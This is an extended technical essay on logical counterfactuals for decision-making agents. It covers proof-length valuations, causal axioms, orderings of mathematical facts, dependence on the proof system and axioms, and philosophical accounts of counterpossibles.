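Suppose φ implies ψ by propositional logic, given A. Then "not φ, or ψ" follows from A, so its value is 1. By subadditivity, the values of not-φ and ψ add up to at least 1. The value of not-φ is 1 minus the value of φ, so the value of ψ is at least the value of φ. Permitted values are therefore monotone, and the lemma follows immediately.

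Diffractor's long proof works by lowering values until φ and not-φ add up to 1, and it doesn't need them to do so at the start. We can therefore begin with the upper limits from condition 1. Suppose for now that there are finitely many basic sentences to combine:

1. Give each sentence the lowest upper limit of any sentence equivalent to it, but no more than 1. Give a propositional contradiction 0. These numbers are subadditive because of the way we count proof lengths, and the assumptions get 1.
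2. Consider all the subadditive ways of giving equivalent sentences equal values that stay at or below these numbers and still give the assumptions 1. Choose one with the smallest total, counting equivalent sentences once. It must be monotone. Otherwise we could lower every sentence to the value of the cheapest sentence it implies, which preserves subadditivity and reduces the total.
3. Take any φ that has a value above 0 and doesn't follow from A. We can't lower its value, so some instance of subadditivity must be an exact equality: for some χ that φ doesn't already cover, the values of φ and χ add up to the value of "φ or χ". The same is true of "φ or χ", so we can keep adding sentences until the whole disjunction follows from A and has a value of 1.
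4. The values of the added sentences therefore add up to 1 minus the value of φ. At least one of these sentences is true whenever φ is false, so not-φ is worth no more than that. By subadditivity it is also worth no less, so φ and not-φ add up to exactly 1.

If φ has a value of 0, subadditivity gives not-φ a value of 1. A standard compactness argument extends the result to infinitely many sentences. So all five conditions can hold together whenever propositional logic alone can't derive a contradiction from A, provided we count proofs by cases as Diffractor does.

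### Back to the decision problems

Diffractor planned to study the market's other properties after proving the main theorem, but the three posts end with the lemma and don't apply the market to any decision problem. We can still calculate some of the values the market would have to be consistent with.

In Eisenstat's original example, PA proves "if A()=1 then U()=0", although action 1 should pay 10. Let the assumptions be A()=1 and the finitely many axioms of PA that this proof uses. They are consistent, so N is infinite. They also refute U()≠0, so U()≠0 gets a value of 0 and the wrong payoff, U()=0, gets a value of 1.

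Adding Con(PA) makes the assumptions contradictory once we include enough axioms of PA to prove Gödel's theorem. With the illustrative lengths used for LaVictoire's valuation, disproving U()≠10 takes about 10 lines and reaching a contradiction takes about 1,000. If N is also about 1,000, U()≠10 has a value of at most 0.01, so the correct payoff has a value of at least 0.99. As with LaVictoire's proposal, someone has to choose the right axioms first.

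Eisenstat's example with a hard sentence remains a problem even with Con(PA). When X is the false claim that PA+Sound(PA) has a short contradiction, action a should pay nothing. But if we suppose A()=a, there is a short proof that it pays 10, while any proof of a contradiction is very long. The wrong payoff therefore again gets a value near 1, unless changing the denominator makes N much smaller than the length of that long proof.

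The five conditions can't prevent this. Whenever φ has a short proof from A and N is large, not-φ has a short disproof, so condition 1 gives not-φ a value near 0 and condition 3 gives φ a value near 1. Traders who bet on the intuitively correct payoff would lose money, and market prices would move toward the values implied by the short proof.

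## Can an order among mathematical facts separate causes from effects?

Diffractor's market would reward traders for reasoning backward from the agent's action to the search that caused it. Better probabilities would not help, because any reasonable assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences respects the theorems of PA, as Eisenstat pointed out in 2016. An agent that conditions on its action therefore gets the same wrong answers as one that relies on proofs. Causal models avoid backward reasoning by specifying which variables depend on which. If mathematical facts had a similar order, a supposition could change only the facts that come after it.

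### Three axioms for causal counterfactuals

In Judea Pearl's causal models, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, we delete its equation, set the variable by hand and solve the remaining equations. Galles and Pearl describe three properties of these counterfactuals in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998):

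- **Effectiveness.** If we set X to x, then X has the value x.
- **Composition.** If setting X to x already gives W the value w, then setting W to w as well makes no difference to any other variable.
- **Reversibility.** Suppose we set X to x. If also setting W to w gives Y the value y, and also setting Y to y gives W the value w, then Y has the value y when we set X alone.

A participant in the May 2015 workshop proposed these axioms as a sanity check for logical counterfactuals and tested provable implication against them. Here x, y and w are sentences, and "setting X to x gives Y the value y" becomes □(x→y).

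Effectiveness becomes □(x→x), which is trivially true. Composition also holds, because if PA proves x→w, then "x and w" has the same provable consequences as x.

Reversibility can fail. Let x be 0=0, w be "7 is even" and y be "8 is odd". PA proves that w and y imply each other, but it doesn't prove y. Undecided sentences also give counterexamples. PA proves that Con(PA) is equivalent to "PA does not prove Con(PA)", but it proves neither sentence.

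(The sentences w and y have to be different. With a single sentence in both places, the two conditions are trivially true, and the axiom would fail even in causal models. The original version overlooked this, as a footnote in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) points out.)

A causal model can fail in the same way if its equations have several solutions. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* gives the example of two variables with the equations X=Y and Y=X, where each variable is 0 or 1. Setting either variable to 1 makes the other 1, but if we set neither, both may be 0. The models of PA correspond to the solutions. Con(PA) and its equivalent are both true in some models and both false in others. 7 is odd in every model, so every claim about what would follow if 7 were even counts as true, as does every claim about the solutions of equations that have none.

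One reader thought the failure of reversibility might be desirable, since a causal loop can have more than one stable state. The participant agreed that it might be, and considered this failure less serious than a failure of either of the other two axioms would have been.

### When reversibility holds

The participant also argued that reversibility holds exactly when PA proves "if x then y, or if x then w". This condition is sufficient because if x leads to y or w, and w together with x leads to y, then x leads to y in either case.

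But it isn't necessary. Let x be 0=0 again, y the sentence □⊥ and w the sentence ¬□□⊥. The depth method gives these values:

| Depth | y | w | y or w | if w then y | if y then w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | false | false | true | true |
| 2 and later | false | true | true | false | true |

"y or w" is false at depth 1, so PA doesn't prove it and the condition fails. But PA doesn't prove either of the last two implications, so reversibility holds vacuously.

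The mistake is to treat "PA proves P→Q" as equivalent to "if PA proves P, then PA proves Q". The first implies the second, but not the other way round. Under the correct, simpler condition, reversibility fails exactly when PA proves from x that y and w are equivalent but doesn't prove y from x.

### Supposing without deleting

The axioms don't rule out backward reasoning. In Eisenstat's original example, PA proves that action 1 leads to PA being inconsistent and to a payoff of 0. Both conclusions satisfy all three axioms.

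But some genuine interventions violate composition. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) gives general axioms for interventions on computer programs that don't include composition, and adds it as an extra axiom for a restricted class of programs. For example, a program that sets X to 0, copies X into Y and then sets X to 1 ends with X=1 and Y=0. If we hold X at 1 throughout, Y ends up as 1, even though X would have ended at 1 anyway.

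A more important difference is that an intervention can overturn a conclusion, while an extra axiom cannot. If PA proves x→y, it also proves y from x together with any further supposition. An ordinary counterfactual can fail when we add a supposition. A match would light if we struck it, but not if we soaked it in water and then struck it. *On the proof theoretic structure of counterfactual inference* (2025) discusses this and a related fallacy. In its example, a man would have been a Communist if he had been born a Russian, and perhaps he would have been a traitor if he had been a Communist, but it doesn't follow that he would have been a traitor if he had been born a Russian.

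Causal models can overturn conclusions because they delete the equation for any variable we set by hand. Adding A()=1 to PA deletes nothing, so the code of A() still connects the action to the search, and we can follow that connection in either direction. To treat mathematics causally, we therefore have to specify which connections to delete.

Halpern's axioms for models without feedback suggest what such an order requires. One variable affects another if changing the first can change the second while we hold some other variables fixed. The recursiveness axiom rules out a chain of such effects that returns to its starting point. Together with the composition axiom, it implies reversibility.

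### Worlds with a direction

Garrabrant's *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* describes what a similar order among mathematical sentences would have to do. A world is any set of sentences of arithmetic, consistent or not, and the actual world contains all the true ones. For each sentence φ, let C(φ) be the world we should imagine when we suppose φ. Garrabrant doesn't define C, but assumes that C(φ) contains φ and that C(φ) is the actual world if φ is true.

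Now assign every sentence to a point in a graph whose arrows never form a loop. C agrees with the graph if it meets two conditions:

1. Sentences at the same point lead to the same world.
2. If supposing φ changes the truth value of ψ, a chain of arrows leads from φ to ψ, with a changed sentence at every point along the way.

The right graph would solve both of the problems so far. In Eisenstat's example, we could draw arrows from the consistency of PA to the search, from the search to the action and from the action to the payoff, plus one directly from the consistency of PA to the payoff. If we then supposed that the agent took action 1, the payoff could change but the consistency of PA could not, so the payoff would be 10. If the universe contained a copy of the agent, written differently, we could put "A()=1" and the corresponding sentence about the copy at the same node, so that supposing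 either would change both.

Garrabrant proves that C agrees with some graph of this kind exactly when C has no "nontrivial cycle". A cycle is a list of sentences in which supposing each one makes the previous one true, and supposing the first makes the last one true. It is nontrivial if the sentences don't all lead to the same world. The proof also shows that such a graph exists exactly when worlds can be given fixed scores so that, for every φ, C(φ) is the highest-scoring world that contains φ.

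This connects causal graphs with the philosopher David Lewis's theory, in which a counterfactual is about the closest possible worlds where the supposition is true. Galles and Pearl similarly found that effectiveness and composition hold in Lewis's theory too, and that for models without feedback the causal interpretation adds no further restrictions.

By the theorem, if two sentences are clearly consequences of each other but lead to different worlds, then the correct logical counterfactuals don't fit any such graph. Garrabrant leaves open whether any such pair exists.

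In Eisenstat's example, if PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed and it would take action 1. Anyone who also thinks that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1 has a cycle. They can still have a graph only if supposing the action leads to exactly the same world as supposing the inconsistency. A small change in the agent's action would then have to affect every other program whose behavior depends on PA's consistency.

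But the existence of a graph doesn't rule out backward reasoning. The graph Garrabrant constructs in the proof puts all true sentences at a single point, with an arrow to it from every other point. Any false supposition can then change any truth, including Con(PA). We need a particular graph to get the right answer in Eisenstat's example, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to construct it.

A reader suggested using a theorem prover to draw the order. Each theorem would get arrows from the lines that its first proof used, and a false supposition could change only the theorems that came after its negation. This leaves open where to put false sentences. It can also give the wrong direction for general laws. PA proves by a general argument that the sum of two even numbers is even, not by checking every pair. If 2+4 were odd, the law should be false, but the arrow may go only from the law to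 the fact that 2+4 is even.

### Proof length as a clock

Jack Gallagher proposed in 2016 that mathematical facts could be ordered by proof length. A proof of length k would count as an observation made at "logical time" k, and influence would pass only from earlier times to later ones. Gallagher combined this with *censoring*, a way of forcing a possibly inconsistent set of axioms to stay consistent.

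In a simple version of censoring, we add the supposition to the axioms and go through the proofs from shortest to longest. We put each conclusion on a list unless its negation is already there, and ignore proofs that use a rejected line. We can try this on the agent that does a long calculation before choosing the ten, supposing that it takes the five. Short proofs put U()=5 and A()≠10 on the list. A much longer proof, which follows the calculation, gives A()=10, but we reject that conclusion because A()≠10 is already listed. The payoff of 5 stays on the list, even though PA refutes the supposition.

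It is harder to censor every effect of the contradiction. By the end of the calculation, the list contains three sentences:

- The calculation ends in 10.
- If the calculation ends in 10, then A()=10.
- A()≠10.

We have kept A()=10 off the list, but the third sentence implies "if A()=10, then r" for any sentence r. Combining this with the second gives "if the calculation ends in 10, then r", and the first then gives r. So any r can get onto the list unless its negation got there first. Conclusions with short proofs are safe, but once the calculation ends, the answer to any question still open depends on which meaningless proof is shorter.

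This version therefore also compares proof lengths, and it has the same problem with Eisenstat's hard sentence. Even when the sentence is false, the payoff of 10 has a short proof, so it goes on the list first and keeps the correct payoff off.

### Which multiplication comes first?

Eisenstat found it intuitive to put some facts before others in the original example, but was pessimistic about finding a general definition. If the order is objective, there has to be a fact about whether 417×596=248,532 comes before or after 251×622=156,122, which Eisenstat found absurd. Part of the problem is that we can't tell which comes first, but Eisenstat also doubted that the available tools were the right kind for building such an order.

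The hard-sentence example works because a sentence can be hard to evaluate without being a consequence of the agent's action. The idea of such an order still has some appeal, because facts that are easy to prove, depend on few others and support many others seem "early". Eisenstat saw LaVictoire's revised conjecture as one attempt to make this precise.

Daniel Satanove, another participant in the discussion, questioned whether proof length was special. Suppose we keep Gallagher's clock but delay every fact of the form a+b=c by one step. Satanove thought that this clock, or something like it, would probably work too, as would any clock that preserves the order of the original. Satanove wanted logical time to describe how a particular agent learns theorems. Proof length fits an agent that tries all short proofs before any long ones, but not one that searches in a more directed way. (A different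 proof system would also change the lengths.)

An order based on the agent's knowledge avoids the question about multiplication but fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts 1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box when it sees the money inside. The small box again holds 1,000.

Suppose the agent sees the million. It learns what is in the box before it chooses, so in this order its choice can't change the contents. Taking both boxes then looks better by 1,000. But the predictor would have foreseen this reasoning and left the large box empty. To get the million, the agent has to consider that the large box would have been empty if it took both, even though it can see that the box is full.

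One could reply that the agent should have avoided learning certain facts. Eisenstat had looked for a satisfactory version of this reply, but each version failed in some other thought experiment. The agent apparently has to suppose the opposite of things it already knows, so the order can't depend only on how probable it considers statements to be. Eisenstat thought that going further would require a richer idea of what an agent is.

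### A graph for the easy cases

Satanove asked whether some theory might work in the intuitive cases, even if it failed in strange ones like the transparent boxes. Eisenstat suggested a causal graph of mathematical statements, in which each node has a full table of what would happen under different suppositions. When the agent learned a new fact, it would update the probabilities as in any other causal network.

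Benson-Tilsen pointed out that this would still fail in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor checks a distant digit of pi. If the digit is odd, it asks the agent for a small payment. If the digit is even, it gives the agent a large reward, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. The agent wants to be the kind of agent that pays before it knows the digit, but after learning that the digit is odd, it updates its graph and sees no reason to pay. Eisenstat, who had offered the graph only for more intuitive problems, accepted this.

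Even for those problems, nobody had a good way to construct the graph. Eisenstat knew of only one proposal that both defined a causal network and worked on some easy examples, and it was rather trivial. It puts the agent's decision first, arranges all other statements in any order, and draws an arrow from each statement to every later one. This works wherever proof-based agents work, but it fails in Eisenstat's original example because it treats everything that provably follows from the action as its effect.

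Eisenstat expected LaVictoire's conjecture to be even harder to express as a causal network, because its valuations are only approximate. An approximate causal network might suit it better, if someone could define one.

### Cutting a path through the proofs

Two later proposals start from proofs instead of a ready-made order. Hobson (2019), in *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs, Part 1*, represents every expression as a point in an infinite graph and connects two points if a single rule turns one expression into the other. Each rule replaces an expression with an equivalent one, for example by adding or removing a double negation, swapping the two sides of an "and", or replacing φ with "φ and φ". A proof is a path from ⊤, the symbol for truth, to the theorem.

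Ordinary proofs also use steps that lose information, such as going from "φ" and "if φ then ψ" to ψ alone. To handle this, Hobson keeps all the lines of the proof in one long conjunction. The rules turn "φ, and if φ then ψ" into "φ and ψ". At the end of the proof, we copy the conclusion and run the steps backward until everything except the copy has turned back into ⊤.

Each rule works in both directions, so the graph has no arrows to separate causes from effects. All theorems are in the same connected region as ⊤, and all refutable sentences are in the region of ⊥. Supposing a refutable sentence connects it to ⊤, which joins the two regions. There is then a path from ⊤ to every refutable sentence, which is the principle of explosion again. Only path length can still distinguish good consequences from bad ones, and Hobson aimed for a procedure based on something similar to proof length.

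In *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, Bunthut (2020) uses Hobson's graph but tries to delete connections, as in a causal model. Changing a single sentence isn't enough, because the old proofs could go through its double negation instead. In the discussion under the post, Bunthut describes a similar problem for a system that derives "not X" the first time it would have derived X. The system continues with correct derivations and soon derives X in another way, which produces a contradiction.

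Bunthut therefore changes a whole set of sentences at once. To find out whether a sentence *e* would have been true:

1. Choose a set of sentences, not including *e*, that blocks every proof of *e*. The set must contain no unnecessary sentences.
2. For each sentence in the set, suppose either the sentence itself or its negation.
3. Remove the steps that lead into these sentences or their negations from anything provable without them.
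4. Connect the sentences supposed in step 2 directly to ⊤.
5. See whether the new graph has a path from ⊤ to *e* or to its negation. A path to *e* counts only if there is no path to ⊥.

A commenter thought the graph would be simpler if its connections could join more than two sentences, because it could then represent inferences with several premises. Bunthut preferred single premises because they help keep the two sides of the cut apart. With several premises, an inference could combine a consequence of the supposition with a fact from the other side.

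Someone who asks what would happen if A() returned 5 supposes one sentence, and Bunthut was stuck on how to get from that sentence to a suitable set. The definition allows very different choices. The set could contain only ⊤, since every proof starts there, but supposing its negation would mean supposing a contradiction. At the other extreme, the set could consist of the last sentences before *e*, such as the double negation of *e*, but then the supposition would already contain the answer. Bunthut hoped to narrow the choice with help from game theory, and then to prove that all remaining choices give the same result.

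Bunthut also suggested why a logical inductor that has run for only a short time often gives sensible answers about false suppositions. If the supposition is closer to the consequence than the axioms are, the inductor will probably find the path from the supposition first. Cutting the graph would prevent it from ever finding the path from the axioms.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

A causal order has to determine what stays the same when we change something. In an example from *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, somebody guesses heads and a coin lands tails. If the guess had been tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But we could also hold fixed whether the guess matches the coin. The guess was wrong, so if it had been tails, the coin would have landed heads. We know this is silly because we know that a guess doesn't affect how a coin lands. But for mathematical facts,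 a logical inductor gives us only probabilities, which don't determine whether to hold fixed the counterpart of the coin or of the match.

The example also shows why we can't always recover a causal graph from probabilities. If the guess and the coin are both fifty-fifty and independent, we learn nothing about whether they match from seeing only one of them. Each pair of the three variables is therefore independent, and a graph that represents all three of these independences can't have any arrows. But a graph without arrows implies that the three variables are jointly independent, which is false because any two of them determine the third.

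Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Dell address a general form of this problem in *Factored space models* (2024). When some variables are fixed functions of others, usually no causal graph implies all the true independences and no false ones. They replace the graph with a space of possibilities built from separate factors. Two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent.

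If we take the guess and the coin as the factors, they are independent however biased the coin is, while the guess and the match are independent only in special cases, such as when the coin is fair. This gives us a reason to hold the coin fixed. But the guess and the match together describe the same four possibilities, so we could take them as the factors instead, and we would then hold the match fixed.

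Applying this to Eisenstat's original example would require a similar choice of factors. If we made the agent's action and PA's consistency separate factors, changing the action would leave PA consistent and the payoff would be 10. But we would choose those factors because we already believe that PA's consistency doesn't depend on what the agent does.

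## Does proof length belong to mathematics or to the reasoner?

Proof length seemed to need no such prior belief about what depends on the agent, because every theorem has a shortest proof whether or not anybody has found it. But the length of the shortest proof depends on how we write proofs and which axioms we start from. An objective account of logical counterfactuals has to give the same verdict, such as "the payoff would have been 10", when we change the proof system, the coding of formulas as numbers or the theorems we can cite without proof.

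### What counts toward the length

Logicians measure proofs in lines or in symbols, and the choice can matter. Friedman and Pudlák showed that a consistent theory needs a proof with many symbols to rule out short contradictions in itself. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, lists as an open problem whether a similar bound holds for lines, and warns that it can fail for some formalizations of PA. One version of Eisenstat's hard-sentence example relies on the symbol bound to show that the correct payoff has only very long proofs. We therefore know that the gap in that version grows if we count symbols, but not whether it grows if we count lines.

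The coding of formulas as numbers is also a choice, and Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, note that there is no canonical one. A new coding changes both the proof lengths and the arithmetical sentence that the agent's search is about, because □φ is a statement about a code number. For the usual codings, PA proves the old and new sentences equivalent and the depth method gives the same results, but the proof of equivalence adds to the lengths.

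It isn't clear where calculation ends and proof begins. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (Burel, 2008) studies a type of proof system that calculates by rewriting expressions. Only the reasoning steps count toward proof length, so 2+2=4 takes a single step. Even very simple rewriting rules can shorten proofs without limit.

This affects the easiest case for proof length, the agent that does a long calculation before taking the ten. If the calculation doesn't count, the refutation of A()=5 may take only a few steps, and the gap would disappear. Burel limits the rewriting to a number of steps polynomial in the size of the expression, so that a computer can check proofs quickly. Under this limit, a calculation that is exponentially long compared with the agent's code would still count. But Burel describes the limit as arbitrary, though natural.

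### How a stronger theory shortens proofs

A stronger theory can shorten proofs far more. Let G be the sentence "G has no PA-proof shorter than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. This is the sentence from Friedman and Pudlák's argument with a googolplex as the limit, so G is true and every PA-proof of it has at least a googolplex symbols. PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom and can prove G by following that argument. This proof is short because its length depends on how many symbols it takes to describe a googolplex, which is very few.

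Gödel announced the first theorem of this kind in 1936. It concerns higher-order arithmetic, which covers numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets and so on. For every computable function f, some theorems provable at one order need more than f(n) lines there but have a proof of n lines at the next order. Gödel never gave a proof, and *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known one.

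The new axiom can be unrelated to the theorems whose proofs it shortens. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a general result in 1971, and the argument for PA is short. Let α be any sentence that PA does not prove. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of PA with an n-symbol proof from PA and α had a proof of at most f(n) symbols from PA alone.

1. For any sentence φ, the sentence "α or φ" follows from α in a line or two.
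2. PA alone proves "α or φ" exactly when PA plus ¬α proves φ.
3. A computer could therefore find out whether PA plus ¬α proves φ. It would only have to search for a PA-proof of "α or φ" up to the length that f allows.
4. But PA plus ¬α is consistent, and no program can decide what a consistent theory of this kind proves. So there is no such function f.

In the bounded version of Eisenstat's example, moving from PA to the stronger theory PA+1 turns an exponential gap in proof length favoring the wrong payoff, 0, into a fixed gap favoring the right one, 10.

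A defender might choose as the official standard a theory with short proofs of everything we care about. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) rules out one version of this idea. For any sound theory S whose axioms a computer can list, there is another such theory T for which the length of S's proofs that T has no contradiction shorter than n grows faster than any computable function of n. The result doesn't cover theories whose axioms a computer can recognize quickly.

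### Gaps that survive

Changing the proof calculus while keeping the axioms affects proof length much less. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Daoud and Pakhomov, 2026) explains that a proof of m symbols in one standard calculus can be translated into a proof of at most C·mᵈ symbols in another, for fixed numbers C and d. A change of calculus can therefore reverse which of two proofs is shorter if one is half as long as the other, but not if the gap is exponential and the numbers are large enough.

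The bounded example used an illustrative proof length of 5,000 symbols plus 50 for each binary digit of n. Suppose that, at worst, a new calculus squares the length of the shorter proof and reduces the length of the longer one to its square root.

| Search limit n | Wrong payoff, old calculus | Right payoff, old calculus | Wrong payoff, new calculus | Right payoff, new calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
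| 10¹² | 7,000 | more than 10¹² | up to 49,000,000 | possibly just over 1,000,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 10,000 | more than 10³⁰ | up to 100,000,000 | more than 10¹⁵ |

For n = 10¹², one proof was originally more than a hundred million times as long as the other, yet the new calculus could reverse their order. It could not do so for n = 10³⁰. So the difference in length between two particular proofs may reflect only the choice of calculus, while a family of increasingly large examples can show a difference that no such translation removes.

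The gap that survives here favors the wrong payoff, which is a problem for LaVictoire's conjecture. The right payoff wins in PA+1, but only by a fixed margin, which a change of calculus might reverse. The agent with the long calculation is a better case for proof length, provided that the calculation counts and has no shortcut.

Changing the axioms can affect proof length more than changing the calculus, even if the new axioms prove exactly the same theorems. Adding a few lemmas as axioms saves at most a fixed number of lines, but switching to a different infinite list of axioms can save more, even without artificial axioms like Craig's. Daoud and Pakhomov compare two natural ways to axiomatize Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but not multiplication. One list includes induction. The other replaces induction with a separate axiom for each prime p, which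 states that every number leaves a remainder from 0 to p−1 when divided by p.

Let Dₙ be the sentence "division with remainder works for every number and every positive divisor up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ". With induction, Dₙ has a proof whose length is polynomial in n. Without induction, a proof has to use the axiom for some prime greater than 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹, and that axiom alone has more than 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹ symbols. For n = 10, this is more than 2⁵¹² symbols, a number with 155 digits.

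Suppose Dₙ were false. Under the second list, any contradiction also has to use one of these enormous axioms, so LaVictoire's valuations can come extremely close to 0 and 1. With induction, a contradiction comes much sooner and the possible range is narrower. So how much we can say about arithmetic without this kind of division depends on which list we choose.

### Distance for a particular reasoner

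A commenter on LaVictoire's post suggested that counterfactuals depend on the mind that considers them. We could measure how long a particular search procedure takes to find a proof, instead of the length of the shortest proof. LaVictoire's objective distance would then be the smallest distance that any search could achieve.

The commenter's example was LaVictoire's awkward case, naive set theory. It assumes that every condition defines a set, so there must be a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set is a member of itself exactly when it is not. In 1893, Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a work whose assumptions had this flaw. Bertrand Russell found the paradox only around 1901 and described it in a letter to Frege, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox*. Buss quotes Frege's warning in the same work that "the length of a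 proof ought not to be measured by the yard".

Suppose Russell's paradox takes 4 lines to derive and an ordinary theorem about sets takes 50. By explosion, the theorem and its negation can each be proved in 5 lines, so LaVictoire's valuation gives each of them 1/2. But suppose a mathematician's search finds the theorem after 50 steps and the paradox after 100,000. The search would also need about 100,000 steps to refute the theorem, so the theorem's valuation based on search steps is about 0.9995. This fits how mathematicians reasoned before 1901.

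Another explanation of their success doesn't involve the order of the search. They mostly used sets that later, apparently consistent, axioms also allow. Their conclusions may have been reliable because they used a safe part of the axioms, whether or not anyone would soon have noticed the paradox. This explanation doesn't help us with an agent, because we can't leave out the axiom A()=1 when it is the supposition we want to explore. We would have to decide which facts about the agent to leave out instead.

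Measuring distance by search also has a drawback, because two reasoners can disagree without either being mistaken. In Eisenstat's original example, one reasoner might start from Con(PA) and the code of U(), and soon conclude that action 1 yields 10. Another might already know the theorem "if A()=1 then U()=0" and first conclude that action 1 yields 0. On the relative account, each answer is correct for the reasoner who found it.

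Worse, an agent can be right by its own standard when it makes an obvious mistake. Benson-Tilsen's agent takes the five instead of the ten if the first payoff it tests for the ten is 0. Its search then finds "if A()=10 then U()=0" before the sensible alternative, so by its own measure of distance the ten would have been worthless. An observer can still say that a different program would have earned more. But to say that *this* agent should have taken the ten, the observer has to use a different search and justify preferring it.

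### Suppositions that the reasoner has not ruled out

A forum post gives a rough sketch of another proposal, the *epistemic criterion*, which depends only on what the reasoner knows and not on proof length. Under this criterion, a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if the agent does not explicitly know that the supposition is false. An agent explicitly knows only the answers it can give with negligible effort, which excludes those it would have to work to calculate.

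For example, an agent that has not factored 3,871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that 11,613, which is 3×3,871, is not prime. The inference is sensible even though 3,871 is 7×7×79. Once the agent finds the factors, it drops the supposition and everything that depended on it. Similarly, an agent can consider every possible output of its own program until it has worked out the real one.

The epistemic criterion describes how someone can reason about a false supposition without explosion, but it doesn't determine what follows from the supposition. In Eisenstat's example, the agent need not know that it won't take action 1, so the criterion allows it to suppose that it will. The agent can still find the proof that action 1 yields 0 and reach the wrong conclusion.

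It also makes some reasonable counterfactuals invalid once we learn more. For example, if we proved P≠NP, we could no longer use Soares and Fallenstein's conditional about the Internet's cryptography. An observer who has seen the agent take the ten also couldn't ask what the five would have paid. Tying logical time to an agent's knowledge ran into the same difficulty when the boxes were transparent.

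### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor, another decision theorist, would avoid logical counterfactuals. In Taylor's example, a robot learns that its source code is A and takes action X. Later it simulates A on the same observations and gets X again. If the robot still believes it could have taken Y, that belief seems to require a possible world in which A returns Y. Taylor doubts anyone could give a good account of such worlds, because reasoning about them for long enough leads to a contradiction.

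Taylor's first alternative, *counterfactual nonrealism*, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot is uncertain about its action and can ask what each action would guarantee, using the ordinary "if … then" of logic. After it acts, those conditionals are no longer informative, because every conditional about Y is trivially true. Proof-based agents already work roughly this way, so they show what can go wrong. Taylor accepts that such an agent would probably need a chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge is a problem for agents with one. One agent would also find it hard to judge another's choice, because they know different things.

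The second alternative is *policy-dependent source code*. A policy specifies an action for every possible series of observations, and one program cannot have two policies. So if the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different program, say B, and would have seen B when it inspected its code. This world contains no contradiction. In Eisenstat's example, the agent that takes action 1 might be the program "return 1". PA would still be consistent, and the payoff would be 10.

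Soares and Fallenstein originally asked about the *same* program, so Taylor is deliberately answering a different question. Taylor's answer implies a different past. If the code had been B, the programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor considers this less strange than a contradiction but hasn't fully worked out the theory.

Demski objected that the most plausible world with different code might be very different from ours. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that going left always pays 10. A program that goes right anyway might be likely only in worlds where the rewards are wildly different, including some where going right pays 100. The agent may then keep going right because of those worlds. Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals require something stranger, that code written to choose the best option chooses right when left is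 obviously better.

Another commenter suggested changing as little as possible, so that the alternative code would be the same as A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor agreed that this was one way to apply the idea. Such a minimal change would limit the changes that worried Demski, but we would still have to decide whether the programmers also changed the agent's copies, or a differently written program that does the same thing.

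### What philosophers say about impossible suppositions

Most standard philosophical theories make every counterpossible trivially true. On Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in all the closest possible worlds where its supposition is true, and this condition is automatically met when there are no such worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) calls this view vacuism and illustrates its problem with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Vacuism counts both "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would be a famous mathematician" and "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" as true, but only the first sounds true.

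Timothy Williamson defends vacuism and explains our contrary judgments as the result of a mental shortcut that usually works but fails for impossible suppositions. *Williamson on counterpossibles* discusses an example in which someone answers 11 to "What is 5+7?". It seems that if 5+7 were 13, the person would still have been wrong. Williamson thinks such judgments fail when we follow the supposition further. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 5+6=12, and after twelve subtractions 0 equals 1, so someone who gave no right answers would have given one.

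A supporter of proof length could reply that the sensible conclusion takes one step, since 11 is not 13, while the absurd one takes twelve. But this comparison again depends on which steps we count, because the absurd conclusion takes only two or three if we calculate 5+7=12 and then subtract 12 at once.

Vacuism makes counterpossibles as useless to an agent as the classical "if … then", so the agent needs another kind of conditional to make a choice. Barbara Vetter has defended a compromise on which counterpossibles are nontrivial only when read as claims about evidence. Suppose investigators have narrowed the suspects in John F. Kennedy's murder to Lee Harvey Oswald and a man called Jones. "If it hadn't been Oswald, it would have been Jones" is then true as a claim about their evidence, even if nobody else would have shot Kennedy had Oswald not done so. This reading suits an agent that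 hasn't yet decided, but it makes a conditional's truth depend on the reasoner.

Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak suggest that in a nontrivial counterpossible, the supposition changes what some of the words mean, so that it describes something possible. The crude cut likewise changes what A() means by treating it as a new symbol with the value 1. It has trouble with differently written copies because we have no rule for which other symbols should change with A().

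Other philosophers, including Daniel Nolan, Francesco Berto and Mark Jago, add impossible worlds to Lewis's theory and look for the closest worlds among them all. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2018) defends a theory of this kind against Williamson. The chapter *Counterpossible Conditionals* adds the principle that, from any possible world, every other possible world is closer than every impossible one. A()=5 holds only in impossible worlds, and the principle doesn't determine which of those are closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question of how to rank them as unresolved.

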